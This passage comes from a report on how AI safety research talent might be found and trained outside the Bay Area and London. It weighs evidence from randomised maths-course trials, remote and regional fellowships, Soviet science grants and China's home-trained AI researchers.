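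The two results are consistent. If 15% of students gained 0.66, they contributed about 0.10 to the average of 0.165, and students who did part of the course contributed the rest.

### Missing exams and the assumptions behind the estimate

About 42% of the students never sat the exam, and Agarwal and Gaule scored them as zero. Students offered the course were five percentage points less likely to miss the exam, a difference that could be due to chance. But with absences scored as zero, better attendance raises a group's average even if nobody has learned more.

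Giving the absent students the median score of the self-study group reduces the estimated effect from 0.165 to 0.113. Giving them a 75th-percentile score reduces it to 0.087, which is no longer statistically significant. The 75th percentile is too high, though, because the absent students had weaker test results and had done less work. Agarwal and Gaule left out Lee bounds, a common worst-case calculation, because with so many exams missing the range would be wide and could easily include negative effects. The course probably helped, but the average benefit may have been nearer 0.1 than 0.16.

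The 0.66 also depends on assignment affecting scores only through the months of participation that the company recorded. Parts of this are secure, since assignment was random, it greatly changed participation, and no student in the self-study group bought the course.

The company's records mostly show who submitted homework, so a student who attended the live classes but submitted nothing would count as inactive. If such students learned something, the calculation divides their gains among too few months and overstates the value of each month. Students who lost the draw may also have studied less out of disappointment, which would make the course look better than it was.

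Extrapolating from one month to four also assumes that the last month helps as much as the first and that everyone would gain equally from staying. But students may leave because they are learning little. The course had almost no effect on students with below-average scores on the selection test (0.006), while the effect on those with above-average scores was 0.254. So 0.66 is a reasonable estimate for the kind of student who persists, but a poor estimate of what the others would gain if an organiser persuaded them to stay.

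### Who gained and who kept going

Agarwal and Gaule expected the course to help most where good training was scarce. The estimated gains were instead larger in capital cities (0.269 standard deviations, against 0.048 elsewhere) and in countries with strong olympiad records (0.196, against 0.093 in weaker ones). The paper's introduction presents these differences as findings, but chance could easily explain both. If there were no real difference, gaps at least this large would appear about 17% of the time for capital cities and 52% of the time for olympiad records. The trial therefore provides no evidence that online courses narrow the gap between well-served and badly served places, and too little evidence to conclude that they widen it.

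It was also hard to predict who would persist. Test scores, sex, age, English, family background and other characteristics together explained about 9% of the variation in participation. Students with higher test scores stayed somewhat longer, and girls took part for about 0.4 fewer months than boys. Living in the capital made no clear difference.

Thirty-nine of the students went on to the next IMO, about 17 from the course and 22 from the self-study group. Students offered the course were no more likely to reach the IMO. Those from the course who did scored 2.8 points more on the combinatorics problems than the self-study group's average of 6.0 and did no better on other topics, which is the pattern a combinatorics course should produce. But with so few students, the 95% range for the difference runs from 0.3 to 5.3 points. Some had also not finished the course, because the first group began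 in April 2023 and that year's IMO was in July.

### The trial in Tamil Nadu

*Identifying and Nurturing Math Talent* (Adajar, Duflo and colleagues, 2025) tested another Art of Problem Solving course on much poorer children, who were seventh-graders at government schools in Tamil Nadu, India, mostly in rural districts. The median father did daily-wage work and had left school after tenth grade.

The team started with exam scores for 112,630 students and gave 9,709 of them a booklet with the first chapter of a self-paced pre-algebra course, written for Americans with stronger backgrounds. They chose 2,490 students for the trial. Students at two thirds of the schools got the course and a tablet with mobile internet. These students also joined WhatsApp groups that encouraged them to keep working.

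Of the students offered the course, 326 (20.3%) completed it. Completion required opening at least 80% of the material, passing at least 90% of the quizzes and solving at least 60% of the challenge problems they looked at. One student attempted 8,098 quiz questions, got fewer than half right, and eventually passed all 36 topics. In both this trial and the other, a minority of the students did most of the coursework, though the 20% here and the 15% there aren't directly comparable because the measures differ.

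Adajar and colleagues also varied how they chose the students and what help they gave them, assigning whole schools at random to each method.

| Method | Students who completed successfully |
|---|---|
| Chosen by school exam scores alone | 11.5% |
| Chosen by exam scores and work on the booklet | 25.6% |
| Chosen by work on the booklet alone | 28.3% |
| Weekly group tutoring | 10.5% |
| Weekly individual tutoring | 17.4% |
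| No tutoring | 28.5% |

The tutors came from top universities and had extensive training, yet their results were poor. Adajar and colleagues call this a puzzle and suggest that able students may not need tutors, that tutors may have made slow progress seem acceptable, or that students may have become passive and waited for help.

The course did less for general problem-solving. On a 20-problem exam, students offered the course solved 2.28 problems on average and the others solved 2.17, a difference that could be due to chance. After the team excluded the 13% of students who cheated, the gap was about 9% and statistically significant. The exam was far harder than the team intended, which made moderate gains hard to detect.

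Both trials support offering many people a small piece of the real work, seeing who does it, and spending more on those who do. Agarwal and Gaule recommend this approach because they could not predict from people's backgrounds who would persist, and the booklet is direct evidence that it works. An alignment programme could send applicants the first week of an interpretability course, with an exercise, and give less weight to their university and grades. This would particularly suit candidates from unfamiliar universities.

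### What helps people persist

Protected time and supervision may matter more than extra explanation. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) studied government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh, another Indian state. All the schools had free access to Khan Academy, an online teaching platform, but students hardly used it. The researchers gave 24 randomly chosen schools a staff member whose only job was to make sure two sessions took place each week. This person fixed the internet connection, protected the slot in the timetable and checked on progress.

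Students at those schools used the platform for 47.4 minutes a week, compared with 7.2 minutes at the 50 comparison schools. Their mathematics scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks. The sessions were a compulsory part of ordinary classes, so the result doesn't apply directly to volunteers studying at home. But it suggests that many students who neglect an online course would do the work if someone set aside a time and place for it.

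There is some supporting evidence from Tamil Nadu, where students who could work together in a school computer lab made almost twice as much progress in the first two months. The advantage faded over the summer holiday, and final completion rates were not clearly different. Messages threatening to take back the tablets may also have helped a little.

Money can serve a similar purpose. TARA, a part-time, in-person alignment course in Australia, asked each participant for a bond of 150 Australian dollars and paid back 165 to those who finished. AI Safety Camp has described its stipends, $1,000 for a team member, as a way to hold people to a commitment. Neither programme has tested the effect with a comparison group. A bond could also deter the people remote training is meant to reach, since 150 Australian dollars is a large sum for a student in Addis Ababa. In the olympiad trial, half the students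 left almost at once despite prizes of $500.

### Remote programmes in alignment research

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is the largest remote research programme in the field. It runs part time for three months and matches newcomers with mentors who have already proposed projects. SPAR offered more than 130 projects between February and May 2026, about 50% more than in the previous round. About 58 were on alignment, model testing and methods for controlling AI systems, and 18 were on interpretability. Many of the rest concerned policy, security or biology. The mentors included people from Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities.

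SPAR applicants choose which projects to apply for, and mentors select participants from among them. Participants work 5 to 20 hours a week, or roughly 65 to 250 hours in total, and need no research experience. SPAR looks for mentors with about as much experience as a late-stage doctoral student, and asks them for 2 to 10 hours a week. With about four participants on each project, as in autumn 2025, each participant gets between half an hour and two and a half hours of a mentor's time a week. The programme ends with an online presentation day for employers.

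Kairos received 6,000 applications for a later round in 2026, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people, or about one in twelve. Competition varies by project. The most popular project in autumn 2025 drew 249 applications, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*.

Kairos has found about 80 people who took full-time jobs at AI safety organisations after taking part in its programmes. An AI agent searched for former participants, and staff then checked each case. SPAR alone had supported more than 800 people by late 2025, so the 80 are fewer than one in ten participants. Some of the others are still students, and Kairos calls its count conservative. Kairos also believes its programmes were the main reason many of the 80 entered the field, partly because some had used no other programme. However, it has published no comparison with rejected applicants.

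AI Safety Camp is older and smaller. Participants join a team for three months to work on a project its leader has already proposed. An earlier edition had 130 participants on 26 projects. AI Safety Camp then commissioned an assessment from Arb Research, a consultancy, which surveyed and followed up with participants and estimated that 5 to 10% of them plausibly become AI safety researchers. For 130 people, that would be 7 to 13 researchers. A preliminary version of the assessment estimated the cost at $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher.

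Two of Arb's directors had attended the camp, and its organisers commented on a draft. Critics also objected to counting researchers at all, because a few people may produce most of the value. That could favour the camp, since a researcher at Apollo Research credited an early edition with bringing them into the field and doubted that any other programme at the time could have done the same. The researcher also knew of several colleagues who had attended.

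BlueDot Impact teaches introductory courses online. According to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Training Programs*, it has trained more than 7,000 people since 2022. Nearly 1,000 participants now have full-time jobs in AI safety. That suggests about one in seven, but the two figures come from different sources, and some participants probably had such jobs already.

Apart Research, which organised the weekend event in Bogotá, uses short research contests to find people for a longer fellowship. Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker, a listing of events, describes a contest for Latin America, Africa and Asia that people could enter online or in person. Clay's dataset includes 52 alumni of Apart's fellowship. Nine of them, or 17%, went on to another fellowship, against 11% across all nine programmes, according to *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*

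Remote programmes also supply participants to the selective fellowships. Clay found 13 people who had moved directly between SPAR and MATS, and nine between AI Safety Camp and MATS. Those were the strongest links among the technical programmes, and LinkedIn profiles probably understate them.

None of these organisations appears to publish jobs or completion rates by home country. AI Safety Camp credits its remote format with widening the field's geographic reach, and SPAR's reach across 55 countries is impressive. But if most of the people who later found jobs already lived in Britain or the United States, the programmes would have recruited more researchers without reaching the places the field misses. Kairos must know where its 80 people lived when they applied, and publishing a table of those countries would largely settle the question.

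### Supervising research at a distance

The mathematics trials tested the teaching of a known subject. A combinatorics course has a syllabus, and a teacher or computer can check the answer to every problem. Introductory alignment courses and programming exercises are similar, so the results apply to them fairly well, except that most participants are older and chose the subject themselves.

In research, nobody knows the answer in advance, and the student has to learn when a result is wrong, when to abandon an idea and which question to ask next. Supervisors often teach this by reacting to the student's work as it happens. No randomised trial seems to have compared remote and in-person supervision in alignment or any similar field.

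The nearest evidence comes from *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2023), which analysed 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications from the past half-century. It found that teams spread across several cities were less likely to produce breakthroughs than teams in one place, in every field and period and at every team size. It counted a paper as a breakthrough if later papers tended to cite it without also citing the earlier work it drew on, which suggests that it changed the direction of research.

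Lin, Frey and Wu also found that members of distributed teams were less likely to work together on conceiving ideas and designing research, and more likely to collaborate on later technical tasks. Similarly, at SPAR and AI Safety Camp, someone has usually chosen the question before the participants arrive. Participants can learn to run experiments this way but get little practice in research taste.

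The study supports only limited conclusions. Teams were not assigned to work remotely, and scientists may form distributed teams for projects that need several specialists and were unlikely to produce breakthroughs anyway. The measure of a breakthrough depends on citation habits and would undervalue a careful test of whether an existing safeguard works, which is useful alignment research even if it doesn't change what other researchers work on. Many of the teams also worked before video calls and shared code were common, although the pattern held in recent years too.

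The study compares remote teams with teams in one place, but a student in Lagos who can't get a visa has to choose between a remote team and no team. Even if distance made mentorship much less effective, remote mentorship would still be much better than none. The comparison matters more to a funder who could bring the same student to London.

Distance may also do less harm once people know each other, as Kahn and MacGarvie's results on former supervisors suggested, which is a reason to spend some time together in person before working remotely. Similarly, Kairos now considers short, in-person workshops the best way it knows to get people who already know about AI safety to work on it full-time. Kairos isn't neutral, since it runs such workshops and had just raised $50 million to expand its programmes, but it also runs the field's largest remote research programme.

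Alignment research is easier to mentor remotely than most sciences because much of it consists of running code on rented computers. A participant in Nairobi can use the same model and tools as the mentor, while a chemistry student would need access to a laboratory.

Remote programmes still face practical obstacles with scheduling and payment. In the olympiad trial, Agarwal and Gaule had to hold separate classes for Asian time zones. They struggled to pay the prizes because of rules on international transfers and because some winners had no bank account. They posted prepaid cards, but many arrived late or disappeared, so they switched to digital ones. A programme that pays monthly stipends would have to deal with these payment problems every month.

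### AI tutors and coding agents

AI can now explain material cheaply, at any hour and in many languages, which removes an obstacle for students who have no teacher at the right level. But in both mathematics trials, most students did not finish, even with excellent materials. Agarwal and Gaule conclude that as AI lowers the cost of teaching, persistence will increasingly be the limiting factor.

They may be right, though their trial doesn't prove it. It ran between 2023 and early 2025, with human teachers and a fixed timetable. Some students may have left because they got stuck or because the course was too fast, and a patient AI tutor could help with either. But human tutors in Tamil Nadu had poor results, which is a reason for doubt, since those students also had someone to ask. AI tutors may even make it harder for students to persist, because a tired student can ask for the solution and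 submit it.

Coding agents change research projects more than they change courses. A newcomer who understands an idea but programs slowly can now build in days an experiment that might once have taken most of a three-month project. This helps people from outside computer science and those whose universities taught little machine learning. But the agents and computing cost money. Kairos has decided to stop limiting its spending on them at SPAR, which should help participants who can't pay for them themselves.

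The same agents can also run the routine experiments that mentors used to give to beginners. Mentors who accepted participants mainly for the extra labour now have less reason to do so, which leaves training them as the remaining reason. Participants will need to contribute judgement earlier, and judgement is the part of research where there is the least evidence that remote supervision works.

AI has also made it harder to tell who did the work. Adajar and colleagues found that about 70% of students cheated on an online quiz with no staff present. Agarwal and Gaule gave their final exam without supervision and tried to prevent cheating partly by removing any problem that the AI tools of the time could readily solve. AI systems now get perfect scores on the IMO, so that precaution would leave few usable problems. A remote programme that wants to recommend its best participants to employers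 will have to observe how they reason in live conversations or supervised exams, both of which take up time that remote programmes were meant to save.

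## Institutions and funding where the talent lives

Remote programmes make it hard to watch how a newcomer reasons, or to keep them working when they are tired or stuck. A research group or fellowship in the newcomer's own city can do both. It also suits people who can't get a visa, have a family to look after, or don't want to live abroad.

An institution can outlast its founders, too. When an online project ends, the team disperses, but a research group keeps some of its former students nearby to supervise new ones and recommend them to employers. Student groups at Harvard and Cambridge became important sources of researchers in much this way. Local jobs also give students a reason to learn the subject, because they can see someone from their own university earning a living from it.

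The case for local institutions and funding is strongest in countries that already train many good mathematicians and programmers but have nobody to pay them for alignment research. Money could put those skills to use fairly quickly there. In a country with few such people, an institution would first have to train them.

### A fellowship in Cape Town

AI Safety South Africa ran a three-month fellowship between January and April 2026 on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems behave when they deal with each other and with people. The ten fellows came from eight countries, only two of them in Africa, so at most four fellows were from African countries.

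The organisers' crowdfunding appeal, Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, gave several aims, including opening a route into the field for Africans and offering a base to researchers from anywhere who face strict visa rules in Britain or the United States.

The full cost in the appeal was $20,500 a fellow, or $205,000 for ten. Stipends were 46% of this, about $3,100 a month for each fellow. Accommodation was 10%, research managers' salaries 9% and computing 2%, or about $400 a fellow. MATS offers each fellow about $30,000 in stipend and computing over ten weeks, before housing, meals and staff. However, most of the difference between the two programmes is in computing, and the cloud company Lambda also gave the Cape Town programme computing. Holding a fellowship in South Africa therefore saves less than it appears from the totals.

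All eight mentors named by the Cooperative AI Foundation work outside Africa, at places such as Google DeepMind, MIT and the University of Toronto, so much of the supervision was presumably remote. On site, the fellows had each other and research managers who helped with their projects and careers. This addresses the main weakness of remote mentorship, the lack of in-person support, without requiring a senior researcher to move to Cape Town.

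One fellow built a test of whether AI agents can judge when to share private information with other agents. Two others built a tool to explore whether agents can faithfully represent people's views in a group discussion. More than 80 guests came to the closing event, and fellows presented their work at a workshop that the Policy Innovation Lab at Stellenbosch University co-hosted. These events introduced local academics to the subject, which a fellowship in Berkeley could not have done.

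It is too early to know how many of the ten will stay in research. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part in its own fellowship since early 2025 and that over 65% have published work from it. That publication rate would be a demanding but reasonable standard for Cape Town. AI Safety South Africa's earlier record is modest. It ran two introductory courses with more than 100 participants each, and says it helped at least ten people make major career changes, including one who became a MATS fellow and one who joined BlueDot Impact.

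PIBBSS, which brings people from other disciplines into AI safety and helped with the first fellowship, planned a second programme to host about 20 researchers in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. It offers $3,000 a month, flights and accommodation. Its previous cohort was in London. The move is good for Cape Town as a place to do research, but PIBBSS recruits mainly doctoral and postdoctoral researchers from all countries, so it may do little for South Africans of undergraduate age.

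The programme's weak point is its funding. A few months before the start, the organisers wanted 12 to 15 fellows but could pay for only six. The funders they have named are all based outside Africa and include the Cooperative AI Foundation, which pledged $100,000, and two funds that specialise in AI safety. If those funders changed their priorities, the fellowship would probably end.

### Smaller programmes in Africa and India

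The ILINA Program in Kenya has lasted longer than most. In 2024 it offered undergraduates a 12-week seminar, in Nairobi or online, and paid recent graduates $3,500 each to attend and then work on a mentored project for at least 20 hours a week. ILINA later sought to raise the stipend to $12,000, in line with fellowships elsewhere, according to Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*. Open Philanthropy recommended $294,000 for ILINA's coordinator, Cecil Abungu, to run a research fellowship for students across English-speaking Africa.

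ILINA reports that it has helped Africans join leading fellowships and AI governance organisations, but gives no numbers. Its 2024 call for applications listed as destinations a governance fellowship, a fellowship on the future of AI and a training programme in animal advocacy. Fellows that year could also choose projects on pandemics or animal welfare. The 2026 *Junior Research Fellowship* has a narrower focus and includes a technical track, so it may produce more alignment researchers than earlier editions.

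Other groups have almost no money. AI Safety East Africa, run by volunteers, received more than 150 applications in 2025, accepted 40 people for its courses and saw 22 of them finish. It turned many applicants away because it had too few people to teach them. The founders paid for everything themselves and, in Manifund's *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)*, asked for $500 to keep the group going, or $5,000 to also complete its participants' projects. They warned that the group might otherwise become inactive.

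The larger sum is about a quarter of the cost of one Cape Town fellow. A funder could easily afford it, but evaluating such a small group might cost more in staff time than the grant. This may be why small groups remain unfunded even when nobody doubts their enthusiasm. A funder could solve this by giving an organisation like AI Safety South Africa a fixed sum to distribute, since its staff are more likely to know the applicants.

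Nigeria has a similar shortage. AI Safety Nigeria runs courses on safety and governance for researchers and officials, many of whom had never encountered the subject. Its organisers have other jobs. In Manifund's *Learn Launch*, community organisers from Nigeria and South Africa proposed monthly training and mentorship for beginners. These projects can introduce people to the field, but neither yet offers a paid research post.

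India has far more trained engineers, yet its best-known alignment programme seems to have stalled. Axiom Futures, which Impact Academy set up, launched a two-month, full-time alignment fellowship in Bangalore in June 2024. Fellows had a stipend, housing, an office, mentors from established organisations and a week in London. Axiom Futures also advertised an eight-to-ten-week careers course that year, in *Launching applications for AI Safety Careers Course India*. It does not appear to have announced a second Bangalore fellowship or published results from the first.

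Impact Academy was recruiting for its global fellowship by November 2024 (Ogar, 2024, *Impact Academy Global AI Safety Fellowship 2025 (Fully-funded)*). If the fellowship replaced the Indian programme, Impact Academy may have concluded that placing people in existing groups was easier than building a new group.

A rich city can have the same difficulty. According to the *Sydney AI Safety Fellowship Review*, an early seven-week programme there provided an office, speakers and mentors, but only one participant had a research project, and the others spent their time deciding what to do with their careers. People with an office and a stipend still need someone who can suggest a good problem and supervise their research.

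### Three choices for Latin America

People in Latin America who want to work on AI safety can join institutions in richer countries, build separate ones with their own models and computing power, or adapt methods from abroad to problems they are well placed to study.

Joining an established institution abroad is the quickest way to become an alignment researcher, because the supervisors and jobs already exist there. Several researchers from Brazil, Argentina and Peru now work at British and American institutions. But each researcher who leaves could have taught students at home.

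Latin America's efforts to build its own language models have so far done little for alignment. The largest is LatamGPT, an open model that Chile's national AI centre coordinates. It uses text from across the region, and its main purposes are technological independence and better representation of local languages and cultures. Its developers do not appear to have published systematic safety tests. Engineers can learn useful skills on a project like this, but most of a funder's money would go to work other than alignment.

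MiJaBench, from a group at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil, is an example of adapting. It used English and Portuguese prompts to try to make models produce hateful content about different minority groups, and found that whether a model refuses can depend heavily on which group the prompt targets. Safeguards often work less well in languages with little training data, so native speakers have an advantage in finding the failures. Adapting is the only one of the three choices where living outside a hub helps the research.

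The region's strongest community is probably the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, which has a couple of hundred members and close links to the University of Buenos Aires. It holds weekly sessions where people reproduce recent papers in code, and offers a six-month scholarship with a mentor and a stipend. Members have published work on monitoring the written reasoning of AI models and on using debates between models to supervise them. Much of this work came from weekend contests and appeared at workshops.

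Two of Latin America's best-known programmes, Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City, have closed. The fellowship is also listed among the destinations of ILINA's alumni. The region's oldest efforts date only from 2022, and no university there seems to have a permanent group working on technical alignment. Without one, someone who does a promising project in Buenos Aires has to go abroad or find other work.

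### What $500 did for Soviet scientists

Giving a grant to someone who already has a job or university place is much simpler than creating a new institution. The best evidence on such grants comes from the former Soviet Union, where public funding for science largely disappeared after 1991. By 1993 the average wage in Russia was about $26 a month, and some scientists received far less or nothing.

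In December 1992 the financier George Soros promised $100 million over two years to support scientists in the former Soviet Union. The foundation he created began with grants of $500, roughly a year's salary, for scientists who had published at least three papers in qualifying journals since 1988. Anyone who had earned more than $1,000 in 1992 was ineligible, and applicants had to declare that they would spend most of 1993 on their research. The foundation went from announcement to payment in four months. It made more than 26,000 of these grants, totaling about $13 million.

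*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) used the three-paper rule to measure the grant's effect. For example, a Moscow physicist who published two papers in 1992 and one in 1988 qualified for the $500 grant, but one whose earlier paper came out in 1987 did not. The two are otherwise very similar, so a later difference in their output probably comes from the grant.

Many eligible scientists never applied, and name-matching errors made the eligibility cutoff less sharp, so meeting the cutoff raised the chance of having a grant by only about 15 percentage points. Ganguli therefore scaled up the difference between scientists on either side of the cutoff to estimate the effect on grant recipients, much as Calaway did with distance to a mentor's school.

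| Outcome | Scientists who just missed the cutoff | Estimated effect of the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Publications, 1994–1997 | 1.7 | 1.9 more |
| Publications, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | 2.9 more |
| Still publishing, 1998–2002 | 50% | 40 points higher |

For recipients near the cutoff, the foundation paid about $100 for each extra paper. The effects were larger outside Moscow, where scientists had fewer other sources of money. The published version of *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017) also concludes that the grants more than doubled publications for scientists near the cutoff, kept people in science and had lasting effects.

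Such a large effect from a single $500 payment is somewhat suspicious, especially since it seems to have peaked six or seven years later. The money may have carried people through the worst period, until they could find other support. But the main estimate uses only nine values of the year that decides eligibility, so its precision is hard to judge. Ganguli did usefully repeat the analysis at a four-paper line, where everyone on both sides qualified, and found no jump in output.

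A second method gives a similar result. Ganguli followed scientists within a year of the cutoff and found that those eligible for a grant published about 20% more each year after 1993 than those who were not. Only about a quarter of the people just above the cutoff had received a grant, so a 20% rise for the whole group is consistent with recipients roughly doubling their output.

The effect on emigration depended on who got the money. The $500 grants had no clear effect on emigration across all scientists near the three-paper cutoff. Among Moscow scientists who were still publishing, they reduced emigration by an estimated 32 percentage points. The foundation also gave $1,000 each to about 2,000 research teams whose leaders had papers in the most influential journals. Those leaders published about 8% more than similar scientists without the grant and were 5.7 percentage points more likely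 to emigrate. Ganguli suggests the money kept them productive long enough to find a job abroad.

The second result is more relevant to finding exceptional researchers. *Who Leaves and Who Stays* found that scientists who left Russia were generally younger and more productive than those who stayed. For the best researchers, a grant at home may therefore be a first step toward moving abroad. A funder who wants more alignment research has no reason to mind this, though a government trying to prevent brain drain would consider it a failure.

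The evidence also comes from people who were already scientists. Those near the cutoff had published their first paper about 17 years before the grants, and the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had about a quarter of the world's scientists and engineers in 1988. The grants preserved skills that others had paid to develop. A similar scheme for alignment would make most sense for machine learning researchers in countries such as Brazil or India, where salaries are relatively low. The evidence is of little use for working out how to train a beginner in Malawi.

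An alignment funder could copy the simple eligibility rule, for example by offering a year's support to anyone outside the hubs who has two papers at major machine learning conferences and an acceptable alignment proposal. The funder could decide quickly, and comparing recipients with people who just missed the threshold would show whether the grants worked. But the Soviet scientists only had to continue their existing work, while alignment grantees would have to change subject, and some would relabel what they already do to get the money.

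Soros never intended to support the International Science Foundation permanently, and about three years after it was created he was cutting it back. Gwynne reported in *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation* that other donors had not followed with lasting grants. Institutions need funding every year, even though one large gift can save careers in an emergency.

### Iran's olympiad team and Maryam Mirzakhani

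National olympiad systems are local institutions too, and far older than any alignment group. Iran began competing in the IMO in 1985 and placed first in 1998. It identified Maryam Mirzakhani through its selective schools, national contests and training camps, and she won IMO gold medals in 1994 and 1995. She earned her bachelor's degree at Sharif University in Tehran and her doctorate at Harvard, and in 2014 became the first woman to win a Fields Medal.

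People cite Mirzakhani as evidence for both local training and migration, and her career supports both. She might never have reached Harvard without the Iranian system, and no comparable doctoral programme was available to her in Iran. One career can't show how often this happens, or how many of her teammates would have done equally well with the same opportunities.

The American entry ban now closes this route to most Iranians, so doctoral training in Iran or another country matters more than it did in the 1990s. The ban also shows the risk of relying on a foreign institution for the last stage of training, since another government can end the arrangement at any time.

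A national olympiad system can improve within a few years, as India's rise from 52nd to fourth at the IMO showed. But it needs teachers, competitions and camps across the whole country, and most of the students it trains will never work on alignment. Governments and mathematical societies have good reasons to fund such a system. An alignment funder would do better to support students who have just finished their last olympiad, for example with a paid research project.

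### Researchers trained at home in China

China is the clearest test of whether talented people have to leave home to do leading work in AI. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. In 2019, 29% of them had taken their first degree in China and 11% worked there. By 2022 the figures were 47% and 28%.

Assuming nearly everyone working in China had also studied there, the share of Chinese-educated researchers who stayed in or returned to China rose from just under 40% to about 60% in three years. The data are now four years old, and a NeurIPS paper is a fairly broad definition of leading research, but a few individual decisions can't explain a change this large.

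In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, studied the careers of the researchers named on papers from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. More than half of those whose careers they could trace had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Researchers did not need to move abroad to help build some of the world's best language models.

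Both studies are mostly about making AI more capable. The closest evidence on safety is ETO's count of articles, in which China was slightly ahead of Europe among the most-cited articles. That count covers much more than alignment, so it is better evidence that China has people who could do alignment research than of how many are doing it.

Few countries could repeat this. China has large technology companies that pay well and own a lot of computing power, and its universities have had decades of public investment. It also has so many science and engineering graduates that a small fraction can fill several research groups in one city. Kenya and Argentina have none of these advantages on a similar scale. India has the graduates but far fewer employers that train advanced models.

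A small alignment group needs far fewer resources than a company like DeepSeek. Researchers can rent computing from anywhere and study downloadable models, so a foundation could provide enough computing for ten people in Nairobi. The foundation would have more trouble giving them the hundreds of nearby colleagues, competitors and possible employers that a researcher in Beijing has.

### Finding senior people

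The main objection to building institutions outside the hubs is that they take years to become good, and need the experienced researchers who have the best reasons to work elsewhere. A funder can rent an office in Lagos within a month, but developing someone there with the research taste to lead a group may take ten years, and important decisions about AI may come before then.

The programmes already described support the objection. The mentors in Cape Town worked abroad, the Sydney fellows had almost no research projects, and Latin America has keen students but no permanent group for them to join. Even ILINA's coordinator is a doctoral student at Cambridge, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*.

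Visiting teachers can fill part of the gap. The African Institute for Mathematical Sciences, which opened near Cape Town in 2003, runs a residential master's programme taught by lecturers from around the world, who visit for about three weeks at a time. Resident tutors support the students throughout. The institute has since opened centres in several other countries and produced more than 2,000 graduates. Its record shows that a new African institution can survive for two decades and teach advanced material without a large permanent faculty. It is unclear what its students would have achieved elsewhere, and visitors would find it harder to supervise a year of research than to teach a three-week course.

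Some senior researchers can also return. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, left Princeton for Tsinghua University in 2004 and set up an undergraduate class that has trained many leading Chinese computer scientists. But Yao was joining a strong university with exceptional students. A new alignment group could offer neither, so it would have a better chance of recruiting someone five years out of a doctorate who already wants to go home.

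The cheapest option is to persuade professors who work in the country to take up alignment problems, because they already have students, a salary and a post that does not depend on an AI safety funder. In Israel, the non-profit ALTER and the national AI association have created an annual prize for AI safety research done in the country (ALTER, 2025). Its advisers include the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. A prize mostly rewards people who would have done the work anyway, but it costs little and can make the subject respectable in a department.

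These replies are strongest for places that already have a good university. There, a sensible order would be to support one interested professor and a few doctoral students, then add a short fellowship with mentors from abroad, and create permanent posts only if the first students do well. Where no such university exists, remote training or help with moving will probably produce researchers sooner.

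### A voice in AI governance

Many local organisations also aim to give their region more influence over how governments and companies control AI. In September 2025 the University of Cape Town opened the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace, and Security with the Global Centre on AI Governance. Jonathan Shock, interim director of the university's AI Initiative, said the aim was to represent Africa's priorities in global debates, according to UCT News' *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*. The UCT AI Initiative lists outcomes that include training more than 20 researchers and influencing policy in at least two African countries.

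There is a good case for this work. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* finds meaningful AI safety activity in only a handful of African states and no dedicated AI safety institute on the continent. It proposes creating one and testing AI systems in at least 25 African languages. Governments will have to regulate systems they did not build, and they need advisers who understand both the technology and their own country.

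Training people in AI policy is a different aim from finding alignment researchers, and the two call for different people. CIPIT's *AI Policy Fellowship Wrap Up Ceremony* (2025) describes a fellowship at Strathmore University in Nairobi that brought together six East Africans to study AI policy. It would make no sense to judge the fellowship by how many of them went on to study the inner workings of language models. A funder also should not count its graduates when estimating how many alignment researchers Kenya produces.

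The aims also conflict over emigration. If a talented Kenyan takes a research job in London, alignment gains a researcher and Kenya may lose an adviser. A programme with both aims should decide beforehand whether this counts as a success, because that affects whom it selects and whether it helps them apply for jobs abroad.

Testing models in local languages serves both purposes. A team that finds a safeguard failing in Yoruba or Quechua can give its government useful information and show the model's developers a flaw they need to fix. The work also gives a young researcher a publishable project that few people in Berkeley could do better.

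## The case for staying concentrated in the hubs

Testing models in Yoruba or Quechua favours people outside the hubs, but few other alignment problems do so as clearly. For most other work, a funder could reasonably spend its whole budget on people who already live in the Bay Area or London, or are about to move there. Mentors are scarce, the most able people may reach the hubs without help, and clumsy outreach can do harm. AI may also automate much of the research before new recruits are ready to do it.

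### Too few mentors

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* concludes that the field is good at producing young researchers but short of senior ones who could supervise them. Employers told MATS Research that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well. An organisation may therefore turn away a beginner it has the money to hire.

Under these conditions, discovering another gifted beginner mainly changes who gets an existing place. If MATS accepts a student from Lagos instead of a student from Boston, the field gains only the difference between the research they would produce. If the Boston student would have produced one unit of useful research, a Lagos student who produces 1.2 units adds 0.2, while one who produces five adds four. A wider search for beginners is therefore worth most if it finds people far better than those who narrowly miss a place today. 80,000 Hours believes that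 the best people are considerably more productive than their peers, so large gains are possible, but fellowships would have to recognise these people when they applied.

The alternative is to recruit people who already have careers. In 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, says organisations struggle to find research managers and executives, among others. A good research manager doesn't need to be a great researcher, and former project managers or executive coaches can do the job well. Yet Kairos and Constellation estimate that fellowships will train around 2,000 researchers in 2026 and only around 300 people for other roles. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* supports further training programmes as long as they target senior people or jobs employers can't fill.

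AI strengthens the case for hiring experienced people. MATS Research's interviewees reported that senior engineers notice and correct an AI agent's bad program design, while junior engineers often accept it and build on it until someone has to rewrite the whole program.

These sources overlap a good deal. Kidd guided the MATS interviews and was also the main source for the 80,000 Hours article. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that, outside its section on grantmaking, it relies heavily on Kidd and MATS. BlueDot Impact reached a similar conclusion in its research, so the shortage is probably real, but nobody has measured how large it is.

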